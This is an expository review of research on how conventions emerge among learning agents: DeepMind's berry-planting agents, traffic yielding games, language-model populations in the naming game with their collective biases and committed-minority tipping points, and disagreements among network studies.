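Lerer and Peysakhovich studied how a newcomer can join a group that already has a convention. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied how such a convention forms. Their agents, built at the AI company DeepMind, began without knowing the rules of their world and preferred different conventions. Many populations came to favour one option, and some agents ended up working for an option they liked less, but agreement was far from complete.

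### A field of berries

The world is a grid with 24 agents and 685 berry plants in five colours, 137 of each. An agent earns 2 points for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other ripe berry. In the standard version, the agents are split into four groups of six, each group has a different favourite colour, and no agent favours the fifth.

At each step, an agent chooses among 12 actions. It can move or turn, fire one of five planting beams, or "zap" another agent with a beam that removes it from the game for 200 steps. A planting beam changes an unripe berry to the beam's colour. Agents eat ripe berries by walking over them. An agent that plants takes on the colour it planted, so nearby agents can see which colour it planted last. Each agent sees only an 11-by-11 window around itself.

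Berries ripen faster when more berries on the map share their colour. The paper gives the chance of ripening at each step as 0.0000025b + 0.000009b³, where b is the number of berries of that colour. This exceeds 1 once b reaches 49, so the printed coefficients or units can't be right. If the cubic term dominates, as it does in the printed formula, doubling the number of berries of one colour makes each ripen eight times as fast and multiplies the supply of ripe berries by 16. A field of a single colour would then supply 125 times as many ripe berries as an even mix of five colours.

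Each single-colour field is therefore a possible convention. Everyone does far better with any of them than with a mixture, but each group would prefer its own colour. Köster and colleagues proved that no agent gains by replanting a single-colour field unless the agent has an extreme preference for another colour. Under a cubic rule, an agent able to change 5% of the berries would have to value its favourite colour more than 1,100 times as highly as the established one to gain from replanting.

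Every agent has its own neural network, which learns only from that agent's observations and rewards. The network combines a short-term memory with what the agent currently sees in its window, and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than the network had estimated. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, and then the field returns to its starting mix. Only what the networks have learned carries over, so the agents have to re-establish their chosen colour in each episode. Most experiments lasted 10 million steps, or 1,250 episodes.

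### Hard to start and hard to finish

Joint projects often face a start-up problem at the beginning, because nobody gains by contributing first if the others may not follow. Once most of the work is done, they often face a free-rider problem, because each member does better to leave the rest to others. Köster and colleagues separated the two problems by changing the starting field and the agents' tastes.

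| Field at the start | Tastes | Berries eaten | Planting and zapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Most | No reason to replant |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Most | Agents learn to do neither |
| Five colours | All the same | Fewer | More planting, less zapping |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Fewest | Much planting, more zapping |

The third row shows the free-rider problem. The agents in that row agreed on the best colour, but their harvest levelled off below that of agents who started with a yellow field. They stopped adding to the leading colour when it reached about 58% of the berries, or 397 plants, although all of them would have eaten more if planting had continued.

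A rough calculation suggests why they stopped there. Under a cubic rule, if n berries already have the leading colour, one more raises the supply by a fraction of about 4/n. To plant it, an agent gives up at least one step of eating. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so all future steps together count as much as 99 steps now. If an agent's harvest grows in line with the supply, the new berry is worth 99 × 4/n steps of eating. This is 2.9 steps when n is 137, but it falls to one step, the least an agent gives up by planting, when n is 396, or 58% of the field.

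The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation ignores the time a berry takes to ripen and the time an agent takes to reach it. The calculation does show the free-rider problem, since even the last berry would be worth about 14 steps of eating to the 24 agents together. It also suggests that the agents may have stopped planting partly because they discounted future rewards too heavily. With a discount factor of 0.999, an individual agent would gain from planting right up to the last berry.

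The start-up problem explains the difference between the last two rows. Both populations began with the same mixed field, and the agents with a common taste established one colour. When tastes differed and an agent planted red, others were likely to replant the berry in blue or green. The groups kept undoing one another's work, and harvests stayed low throughout training.

### What decides which colour wins

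Köster and colleagues varied the size of the largest group, which preferred yellow, and divided the other agents equally among three colours. When the largest group was below a certain size, hardly anyone added to the leading colour, but above that size, planting rose quickly to the level needed for a 58% share. Yellow was widespread in all seven runs that produced large harvests, though some populations with a large yellow group still failed.

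In one experiment, 16 agents earned 2 points for their favourite colour and 1 for others, while the team varied the reward that the remaining eight received for theirs. The field moved towards the smaller group's colour only when that group's preference was very strong. The cubic rule again gives a rough idea of how strong it had to be. If each group planted its own colour, the field would split about two to one, and one more berry of the larger group's colour would add eight times as much to the supply as one more of the smaller group's. A member of the smaller group would therefore do better to plant its own colour only if it valued that colour more than eight times as highly as the other.

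The team also expected a few enthusiasts to help their group by planting first. They compared groups of eight whose members all earned 3 points for their favourite colour with a group whose members earned between 2 and 5 points, also averaging 3. The uniform groups generally did better, although there were only six runs. The less enthusiastic members of the mixed group may have been too easily drawn to other colours.

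Brightness also affected which colour the agents settled on. With four groups of six, the team raised the sum of one colour's red, green and blue values from 200 to 450, and that colour became dominant during training. They repeated this with different colours. The agents' networks all have the same design and respond more strongly to bright objects, so a shared design can break a tie much as a shared background does among people. Piper's argument about salience, in which people choose an option because they expect it to stand out to others, doesn't apply here because the agents do not reason about one another.

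Zapping made agreement harder, as one colour became more dominant when the team disabled the beam. Agents zapped each other more when walls divided the map into four connected areas. These results give little support to the idea that punishment helps a convention form, but the agents could zap anyone for any reason, including to keep nearby berries for themselves.

### Working for another group's colour

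In longer runs, the team used groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents. Each group at first learned to plant its own colour. The largest group, which preferred red, made up less than half the population, but red gradually spread. The blue group began planting red, and later the yellow group did too. Total planting fell as agents stopped overwriting one another's berries. Runs with other random starting networks gave similar results.

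An agent may plant against its own taste because doing so can earn it more reward. For an agent that prefers yellow, a yellow berry is worth twice as much as a red one. Under the cubic rule, however, planting red adds more to its rewards once there are about 26% more red berries than yellow (173 against 137, for example). Each episode starts with an evenly mixed field, so red gains such a lead only after enough agents have planted it. The largest group therefore has to learn first, and its planting then changes which berry the others gain more by planting.

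Agents can also keep a convention that nobody prefers. When all 24 agents preferred red berries but every episode began with a yellow field, they did not replant it with red. A yellow berry earned them half as much as a red one, but the first few red berries would have ripened very slowly. The team set up this convention in advance, so the experiment shows how agents maintain a convention rather than how they create one.

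### Habit in place of common knowledge

Psychologists distinguish model-based learning, in which a person plans using knowledge of what actions lead to, from model-free learning, in which a person gradually adjusts the value of each action through experience. A planner who learns that a reward has lost its value can change their behaviour immediately, while someone acting from habit needs to experience the change repeatedly. The berry agents are model-free, as are Q-learners and agents using HCR. As Köster and colleagues point out, Delgado's agents and those of Shoham and Tennenholtz were given the possible conventions as two actions. The berry agents had to discover together that a field of one colour was worth having.

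The team argues that some human conventions may form in this way. In David Hume's example, two people rowing a boat find a common stroke by trial and error, even if they share no language. If the wind changes, they have to practise again. Jazz bands and dance partners need rehearsals for the same reason. Other conventions, such as several countries' decision to adopt the euro, depend more on reasoning.

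A further experiment tested whether the agents could adjust quickly. The team trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow, and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode. The agents did not learn to switch to whichever colour had the most supporters in an episode, as planners might have done. This would be expected if they acted from habit, but an agent that sees only a small window also has little chance to count supporters.

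The berry agents have neither the expectations nor the common knowledge that Lewis required, so their behaviour supports the weaker definition, under which a convention only has to sustain itself. They also fail Lewis's condition that everyone have roughly the same preferences over outcomes. But Köster and colleagues use the term "convention" very broadly, applying it to 11 stable states: five in which the field is a single colour, five in which one colour has about 58%, and the original state, in which no colour leads. The original state solves no coordination problem, so it is hard to see why it should count.

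The simulation shows that habit can be enough to form a convention in one artificial world. It can't show how often human conventions form this way, and Köster and colleagues say they don't know. They also accept that people may set up a convention by reasoning and later follow it from habit, which they think may be true of driving on one side of the road. Both routes lead to the same habits, so a habit is weak evidence of how the convention began.

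Simple learners can also fail where people succeed. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners compete repeatedly for a prize worth most to an agent that reached it alone. If several but not all agents reached it together, each got a small fixed share, and if all did, they got nothing. The best arrangement was to take turns. The learners often scored above 0.9 on a conventional measure of fairness, because their total rewards were similar. But they did worse than agents that moved at random on six measures of turn-taking, by 34% to 74% on one measure.

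By contrast, some human pairs in Hawkins and Goldstone's two-target experiment took turns almost perfectly. The comparison is loose, because the games differ even when both have two players, and Papadopoulos and colleagues used a much simpler learner than Köster's team did. It still counts against treating model-free learning in general as a good model of how people coordinate.

Other researchers give beliefs a larger role. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), each agent starts with a set of possible rules and, for each one, a probability that everyone else follows it. These expectations help agents coordinate by linking what each agent believes about all the others. An agent can treat others' behavior as evidence about a general rule, whereas the agents in Köster and colleagues' berry environment have to learn from their own rewards.

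### When giving way has a cost

In Sugawara's first yielding game, both drivers earned the same amount whenever one went and the other waited. At a real crossing, the driver who goes first usually gains more. Puelma Touzel's *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* treats the crossing as a game of chicken. In a standard version, both drivers get 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.

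| Game | Best reply to a driver who yields | Best reply to a driver who goes | Can a rule about who yields sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding game with equal payoffs | Go | Yield | Yes, and neither driver minds which |
| Chicken | Go | Yield | Yes, but each would rather go first |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Go | Go | No, it needs some further incentive |

A shared signal can help in chicken. Without one, drivers who randomise stop two-thirds of the time in equilibrium and average 2.33. Suppose a traffic light is equally likely to show red to both drivers, green only to the first or green only to the second. If both obey it, their average rises to 2.5. When a driver sees red, the other driver also sees red half the time, so stopping earns 2 on average and going earns 1.75. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the signal links the drivers' choices and neither gains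 by ignoring it.

Puelma Touzel treats a norm as a rule for acting on the signal together with a belief about how the other driver will act on it. The belief affects whether adopting the rule is rational. But the payoffs depend only on what the drivers do, so drivers who obeyed the light out of habit would earn just as much.

Drivers approaching a crossing can also change their minds, braking now and going later. *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023) models this as a Markov game in which cars on two crossing roads choose "go" or "stop" at each step. Each step carries a penalty for delay, and a collision carries a larger penalty for both cars. As in Sen's experiments, each learner met random partners from a pool. Each learner trained two neural networks, one that gave more weight to a shared goal, such as avoiding crashes, and one that gave more weight to the learner's own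 progress.

The researchers then paired these cooperative and selfish policies in all four combinations, simulated 1,000 games for each, and compared the average payoffs. From some starting positions, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a selfish policy did better against either kind of partner, but both cars did better if both cooperated than if both were selfish. Pressing on against a selfish driver can give a higher payoff than waiting only if a crash is unlikely from that position or reduces the payoff less than waiting does. With a larger penalty for crashing, the crossing could become a game of chicken.

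The highway game had no such dilemma. Cars on two lanes could also change lanes, and they earned a reward for forming a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling together. A car earned a higher reward by cooperating, whatever its partner did. The researchers conclude that these dilemmas exist at intersections but not on highways, which is too general, because their highway game rewarded cooperation directly. A driver who wants to merge into a full lane may face much the same conflict as one at a crossing. The researchers compared the payoffs of policies they had trained to be cooperative or selfish, so their results show where a conflict exists but not which rule learners would settle on.

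### Right of way in later simulations

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) did let two agents learn for themselves which would give way. Each had to cross a 64-by-64 grid, with a large penalty for colliding and a small one for each step. When their paths crossed at right angles, one agent learned to go straight ahead and the other learned to wait. When they faced each other, one stepped aside. Whichever agent happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight, and the other adapted.

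Once one agent always goes straight, the other does best to avoid it, and the first then has no reason to change, though Reddi and Vinnicombe had thought it more natural for the two to share the delay equally. The convention is specific to these two agents, so a third agent could not use it to decide what to do, as it could with "yield to the right". If chance decides the roles separately in each training run, two agents from different runs will both go straight about a quarter of the time.

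Larger simulations have produced rules that resemble real traffic law. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, rewarded cars for reaching their destinations quickly without crashing. At an intersection, the car that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time. Up to a point, cars kept to lanes and obeyed traffic signals more consistently when there were more cars and when their sensors were less reliable. A car with poor sensors benefits more from using the signal to predict what others will do, since a car that can see everything can cross safely on red.

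However, all of Pal and colleagues' cars used the same neural network, so they could not learn different rules. The experiment shows which rules are useful for traffic, but not how separate learners come to share one. The 85% may also include cars queuing in the same lane, which have to leave in the order they arrived.

Some rules are also better than their alternatives. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), north–south traffic was 30% heavier than east–west traffic, and the east–west cars learned to stop. That rule caused less delay on average than the reverse would have, so the choice was less arbitrary than the choice between left and right.

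More recent work is a reason to check whether agents share a rule at all. Sisask and colleagues' self-play cars avoided collisions at junctions without respecting yield lines. The researchers also tested the cars in 64 encounters with pedestrians at crosswalks. The cars stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. When pedestrians were already walking, the cars stopped for 14%, passed behind 71% and drove in front of the other 15%. The pedestrians followed fixed paths, so only the cars could adjust.

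This kind of adjustment may work only with familiar partners. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), cars trained by self-play with a simple reward almost never hit other cars controlled by the same policy. They did much worse among cars that followed a standard traffic formula, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap.

A test in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a shared rule. Agents on a ring learned to travel together in one direction. In the runs where this happened, on average 96% of cooperators and 86% of defectors moved that way more often than the other. When the researchers replayed the learned rules in two of the conditions, the agents travelled together in all 100 new runs, but they never did after the researchers removed the rules' left–right bias. The pattern therefore required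 a shared direction, but the researchers note that the test does not show what an agent would earn by going the other way. Without that comparison, it is uncertain whether the direction is self-sustaining.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) use a narrow tunnel to test whether agents can break a tie over who goes first. They note that the same problem has occurred in self-driving systems already in use, such as Waymo's.

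## Ashery and colleagues: language models that settle on a shared name

Köster and colleagues' berry agents began with untrained networks and took millions of steps to form their habits, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from text before its first interaction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that populations of such models settled on a common name, usually within 15 rounds, even though agents interacted only in pairs. The populations also favoured particular names, even when single agents with no history showed no preference. Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour the models had learned from texts about such games.

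### One round of the naming game

In the original naming game, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. A speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has the word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list. Ashery and colleagues used a version closer to the matching game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a fixed set. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ.

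A program describes the game to the model in a prompt, the text that the model responds to. The prompt contains the rules, the names in random order, and the agent's last five encounters, with each player's pick and the points earned. These are followed by the question of which name "Player 1" should pick. The prompt mentions only one partner, although the partner changes from one encounter to the next. It also includes an instruction to think step by step, but the model has to give its answer first and the program stops the output after six tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model can't reason in writing before it chooses.

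Suppose the names are Q and M and the agents run on Llama 3.1, a model from the company Meta. With no history, an agent picks M 50.8% of the time. In their first encounter, one agent picks Q and the other picks M, so both lose 50 points, and the program adds the encounter to both histories. The agent that picked Q will now pick M with probability 95.1%, and the agent that picked M will pick Q with probability 99.5%. (The journal prints 0.0951 for the first figure, but the 2024 preprint has 0.951, which must be right because the probabilities of Q and M add up to 1.)

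After a mismatch, each agent switches to its partner's name, so if the two met again immediately, they would mismatch about 95% of the time. Two Q-learners can get stuck in the same loop. In a larger population, the agents soon meet others, and they stop switching once they match because they repeat a successful name more than 99% of the time.

### Learning without changing the model

A Q-learner adjusts its stored estimates after each encounter, and Köster's agents changed the weights of their networks. In the naming game, the model stays the same and only the history in the prompt changes. Once five newer encounters have replaced an older one, it no longer directly affects the agent. The model therefore works as a fixed rule that turns a short history into a probability for each name.

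HCR with a limited memory is also a fixed rule of this kind, but it is slower to abandon a name. After a match on M and then a mismatch, M has earned 50 points in total, so an HCR agent would keep it, whereas the Llama 3.1 agent switched to Q 84% of the time. The more important difference is that HCR treats all names alike.

### How quickly the populations agreed

The team tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. Three of the models reached a shared convention by round 15, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. In the team's later papers, a round has as many encounters as there are agents. If that was also true here, each agent had about 30 encounters in 15 rounds.

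Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as populations of 24. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that in the original naming game, where any agent can meet any other, the total number of encounters needed for consensus grows as the population size to the power 1.5. Going from 24 agents to 200 should therefore nearly triple the number per agent. The fixed set of names probably explains part of the difference, because agents did not have to eliminate a growing stock of invented words.

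People can also agree in this way, as in the face-naming experiment that Centola and Baronchelli published in 2015 and that Hawkins and colleagues describe. The groups that failed to settle on one name were on rings or on random networks with four neighbours per person.

### A preference that appears only with a history

If all names are equally good, each should become the convention equally often. To test this, the team gave agents only Q and M to choose from and ran each model's population 40 times.

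| Model | Single agents picking M with no history | Runs won by M / Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 / 14 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 / 4 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q at first, yet their populations settled on M every time. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

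Some preferences were present from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did their populations. Ashery and colleagues explain the results for Q and M differently, by how a single Llama 3.1 agent responds to its first two encounters. The table compares each history with a copy in which the two names are swapped.

| Remembered encounters | Chance of playing M | Chance of playing Q with the names swapped |
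|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent with no preference between the names would have equal figures in each row. Llama 3.1 plays M more often than Q in every row, by far the widest margin coming after two mismatches. Averaged over all eight histories, it plays M 56.3% of the time at its third encounter. Two agents at that stage match on M in 32% of encounters and on Q in 19%. Agents nearly always repeat a name after a match, so M's lead then grows.

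Nobody has explained why the model treats the two letters differently. Further training to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training had almost no initial preference between two random strings of characters, but it chose one of them 63% of the time after one encounter.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and say that it is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. But the table describes an isolated agent, and the bias is already in each agent's rule. Testing an agent with an empty history does not reveal it. Interaction determines which histories agents acquire, and so how much the bias matters.

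### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated large populations without querying a model for every choice. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so the team obtained the model's probabilities for each history once and had simulated agents look them up. They did this for Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", for which bias would matter more than it does for letters.

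In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen an initial preference, reverse it, or create a preference where there had been none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The direction of the preference also depended on the model. Populations of QwQ and Phi-4 tended towards "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama tended towards "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

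Larger populations made the outcome more certain. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the agents settled on "African" in 63% of runs in the smallest population for which the team gives detailed results and in every run in the largest. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Chance matters less in a large group. If agents choose independently between two names, the share choosing one of them typically varies by about ten percentage points among 24 agents, but by only half a point among 10,000. The push from the agents' rule does not shrink this way. Under HCR there is no such push, so either name could win in a population of any size.

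Flint and colleagues also used the stored probabilities in a mean-field equation, the method Delgado had applied to the majority rule. The equation correctly described the outcome in large populations. Researchers can therefore find the collective bias from a complete record of how one agent responds to every history, without running a population experiment.

Llama populations above a certain size never agreed when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", the equation shows that full agreement on either word is unstable. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had also found that language models could agree on arbitrary choices only below a critical group size, but their agents could see what the whole population was doing.

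### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues next started populations in full agreement on Q or M and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other name. These agents are like the fixed agents in Sen's experiments, except that they face a population that has already settled on a name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the population to the other name.

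| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With every model except Claude, the name that usually won when agents started with empty memories was also harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so their agreement on Q was not self-sustaining and therefore not a convention. Overturning M among Llama 2 agents took 16 committed agents, too many to be a minority.

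The comparison between models is rough. Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters, and the team ran three trials with them instead of ten. For the other models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

In a 2018 experiment with people, Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority could overturn a convention once it made up about a quarter of the group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) puts this transition in people between 21% and 25%. Claude's result is at the bottom of that range, but it comes from a single pair of letters. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven other models, and none was in the human range. Two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. In two more models, even a minority of 40% failed to overturn the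 convention.

### Networks of up to 100,000 agents

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had put only 16 language-model agents on networks. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For three of the four models, agreement was fastest on a complete network, where any agent could meet any other, and slowest when each agent had four random neighbours. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three word pairs the order was reversed. The largest slowdown was about twelvefold, with QwQ. With 16 neighbours, QwQ populations took at most 1.8 times as long as on a complete network.

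A sparse network could also produce agreement where a complete one did not. Large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young" when any two agents could meet, but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours. They again failed to agree when the program reshuffled the links before every encounter, so agreement depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on their position in the network. On a network of 10,000 agents with large hubs, the median share was 3% if the committed agents were the hubs, 16% if they were chosen at random, and 35% if they were the agents with the fewest links.

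These figures are closer when measured by encounters, because hubs have more of them. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 links each, compared with 8.6 for the population, so they account for about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents account for the same share, and the least-connected 35% for about 17%. At each median, about one partner in six would therefore be committed. The match is approximate, since the medians combine different models and words, but it suggests that hubs are powerful mainly because other agents meet them so often.

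All these tipping experiments with stored probabilities used two names. With more names, agents can also shift from one convention to another indirectly, which can change how many committed agents an attacker needs. *Indirect tipping* (2026) examines these indirect shifts.

### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have been reproducing what they had learned from research on coordination games. They showed 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a name after a success, but they were less reliable at predicting how the game would end. Replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols would not remove the problem, because the models could still recognise the structure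 of the game.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues report that every model they questioned answered that it was playing against one partner. The obvious strategy for such a game is to keep the first name that succeeds, but if every agent in a population did so rigidly, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. Knowing the game also doesn't determine whether an agent should pick Q or M. If the agents had merely been acting out a stable agreement, they would not have switched to the names used by committed minorities.

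These are good reasons to think that the models were not repeating a known result, but their training data may still have influenced how the agents responded to matches and mismatches. That matters little for whether a population can reach agreement through encounters in pairs, since Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents also had a ready-made rule. It matters more for comparisons with people, because if the models learned how to play from accounts of human behaviour, a similar result is not independent evidence of how human conventions form.

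Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the code that deletes all names except the matched one after a success, which they say makes repeating that name trivial. Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. Flint and colleagues' simulations answer the objection more directly, because their agents had only the last five encounters and the model's probabilities, no names were deleted, and most populations still agreed.

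Bin Tareaf's experiments show how a shared preference can look like negotiation. Ten of twelve smaller models formed conventions in groups of 24 agents with ten names to choose from. With five of these models, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 encounters. These five reached a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest the test could detect one. When each agent saw the names in a different order, they needed 75 to 129 encounters but still settled on the same name. Piper thought people needed a shared background for one option to stand out, and copies of one model have such a background.

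Ashery and colleagues randomised the order of names, and their agents usually failed to match at first, so instant agreement on the first name listed cannot explain their results. But small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In Bin Tareaf's tests, presenting an agent's description as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of Phi-3 populations that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Populations using a small version of Llama 3.1 never formed one under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested.

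## Where the network studies disagree, and why

Like Bin Tareaf's results with language models, the older results for agents on networks are sensitive to the experimental settings, and on two points the studies seem to contradict one another. Delgado found scale-free networks almost as fast as complete ones, while Villatoro and colleagues found that they almost never reached full agreement. Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents with few neighbours agreed soonest, while Villatoro and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found the reverse. The experiments differed in nearly everything that could matter:

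| Setting | Delgado, 2002 | Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008 | Villatoro and colleagues, 2009 | Villatoro and colleagues, 2011 | Yu and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Matching, +1 or −1 | Matching, +4 or −1 | Reward based on both partners' past actions | Matching, or the 2009 reward | Matching, +1 or −1 |
| Network | Ring, small-world, scale-free, complete | Grid, from 4 neighbours to everyone | Ring, scale-free, connected stars, complete | Ring, scale-free | Grid, small-world, scale-free |
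| Who updates | Both partners (HCR) or one agent (majority rule) | Each agent, once per iteration | Both partners, or only the one that starts | Not stated | Every agent, after playing all its neighbours |
| What agents observe | Own payoff (HCR) or all neighbours' actions (majority rule) | Own payoff and partner's action | Own reward | Own reward | Each neighbour's action and the reward from it |
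| Learning rule | HCR or majority rule | Q-learning, WoLF-PHC, fictitious play | Q-learning | HCR or Q-learning | As in 2008, with a vote |
| Exploration | None (HCR), very little (majority rule) | 10% (Q-learning) | 25% | None (HCR), 25% (Q-learning) | 10% |
| Population | 100 to 100,000 | 225 | Mostly 100 | 100 | 50 to 1,000 |
| Criterion | 90% on one action | Average payoff of 3.5 | 100% on one action | 100% on one action | 90% on one action |
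| Unit of time | One encounter or update | 225 encounters | One encounter started by each agent | One pairing for each agent | One round with all neighbours |

Any two studies in the table differ in more than one setting, so comparing their published results alone can't show which setting caused them to disagree. Experiments in which one team changed a single setting are better evidence.

### Scale-free networks and the last tenth

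The threshold explains at least part of the first conflict. Delgado's largest scale-free population under HCR had 50,000 agents, so 5,000 could still have been playing the other action when the threshold was reached, enough to form more than a thousand claws of four agents each. Delgado also plotted the share of agents playing A over time in networks of 10,000 and described fast convergence on the scale-free ones, but a few dozen agents still playing the other action would hardly show on such a plot.

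Both sides agree that scale-free networks bring 90% of agents to the same convention relatively quickly. Villatoro and colleagues reported failures only after they began to require unanimity.

Unanimity also becomes a stricter test as the population grows. Suppose there is one stubborn group per 1,000 agents on average. A network of 100 agents then has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a network of 10,000 almost certainly contains several. Delgado's larger populations might therefore have failed to reach unanimity even if such groups were rare.

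The learning rule explains less of the disagreement. Villatoro and colleagues tried HCR and two forms of Q-learning, and with each rule about 99% of their scale-free networks failed to reach full agreement. Switching from HCR to Q-learning therefore can't have caused the failures.

The number of agents that learn from an encounter can't explain the disagreement either. Villatoro and colleagues varied this number while keeping the network, reward and threshold the same, and scale-free populations failed to agree fully only when both partners learned. But both partners also learned under Delgado's version of HCR.

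Other rules may still reach consensus more reliably. In *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues found that agents playing the naming game always reached global consensus, except on some networks divided into communities. An agent in that game can hold two words at once. If an agent that uses word B hears word A twice in a row from a neighbour outside its group, it drops B, however many earlier partners said B. This may be why small groups are less able to keep a separate convention, but the networks may also have differed from Villatoro's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

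### One link or several

The third possible explanation is how the program grew the network. Delgado used two kinds of scale-free network. To grow the first, at each stage the program added two links with probability 40%, rewired two with probability 40%, and otherwise added a new agent with two links. It therefore added an average of six links per new agent, two from the agent itself and four elsewhere. Each link joins two agents, so this gives the reported average of 12 links per agent. Rewiring could leave an agent with a single neighbour, so a few dependants were possible.

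In the second kind, which Delgado used only with the majority rule, each new agent arrived with six links and the program rewired nothing. A group can hold out securely only if each member has more than half its neighbours inside the group. An agent with six neighbours needs at least four of them in the group, so the smallest such group has five agents, all linked to one another. Such groups should be rare in a network with little clustering.

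When each new agent brings only one link, nearly every network should contain claws. Yu, Tan and colleagues varied the number of links directly in their adaptive-learning experiments, and giving each new agent a second link raised the share of runs with full agreement from 3% to 100%. How the network is built therefore matters, at least for learners that adjust their exploration.

Network construction is a less certain explanation for the difference between Delgado's and Villatoro's results. Villatoro Segura's thesis indicates one link per new agent. But in the paper where they count claws and caterpillars, Villatoro and colleagues say only that they generated the networks with methods from Delgado, Pujol and Sangüesa's 2003 paper, and do not give the number of links. If those networks had about 12 links per agent, the threshold would have to explain most of the conflict. Running Delgado's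 networks until every agent agreed would help settle the question, but neither team reports doing so.

### Eventual agreement and a million steps

Even if Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem applied to these networks, a failure to agree within a million steps would not contradict it. The theorem guarantees agreement in finite time, but that time can be far longer than a million steps.

The difference is easiest to calculate for Delgado's majority rule, under which an agent always has some chance of going against its neighbours. If the centre of a claw has three dependants playing B and one outside neighbour playing A, then with β = 10 it switches to A with probability 1 / (1 + e^10), or about once in 22,000 updates. In a population of 100, where the program updates one agent per step, this takes 2.2 million steps on average. The claw is certain to break up eventually, but there is about a 63%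 chance that its centre won't switch in a million steps. With ten dependants, the average wait is about 1.3 billion steps.

HCR with Delgado's short memory would break up the smaller claw much sooner. The centre switches after meeting the outside neighbour twice in a row, and each dependant follows if it then meets the centre twice before the centre switches back. By a rough calculation that assumes the centre meets its four neighbours equally often, the claw should last at most a few thousand of the centre's encounters.

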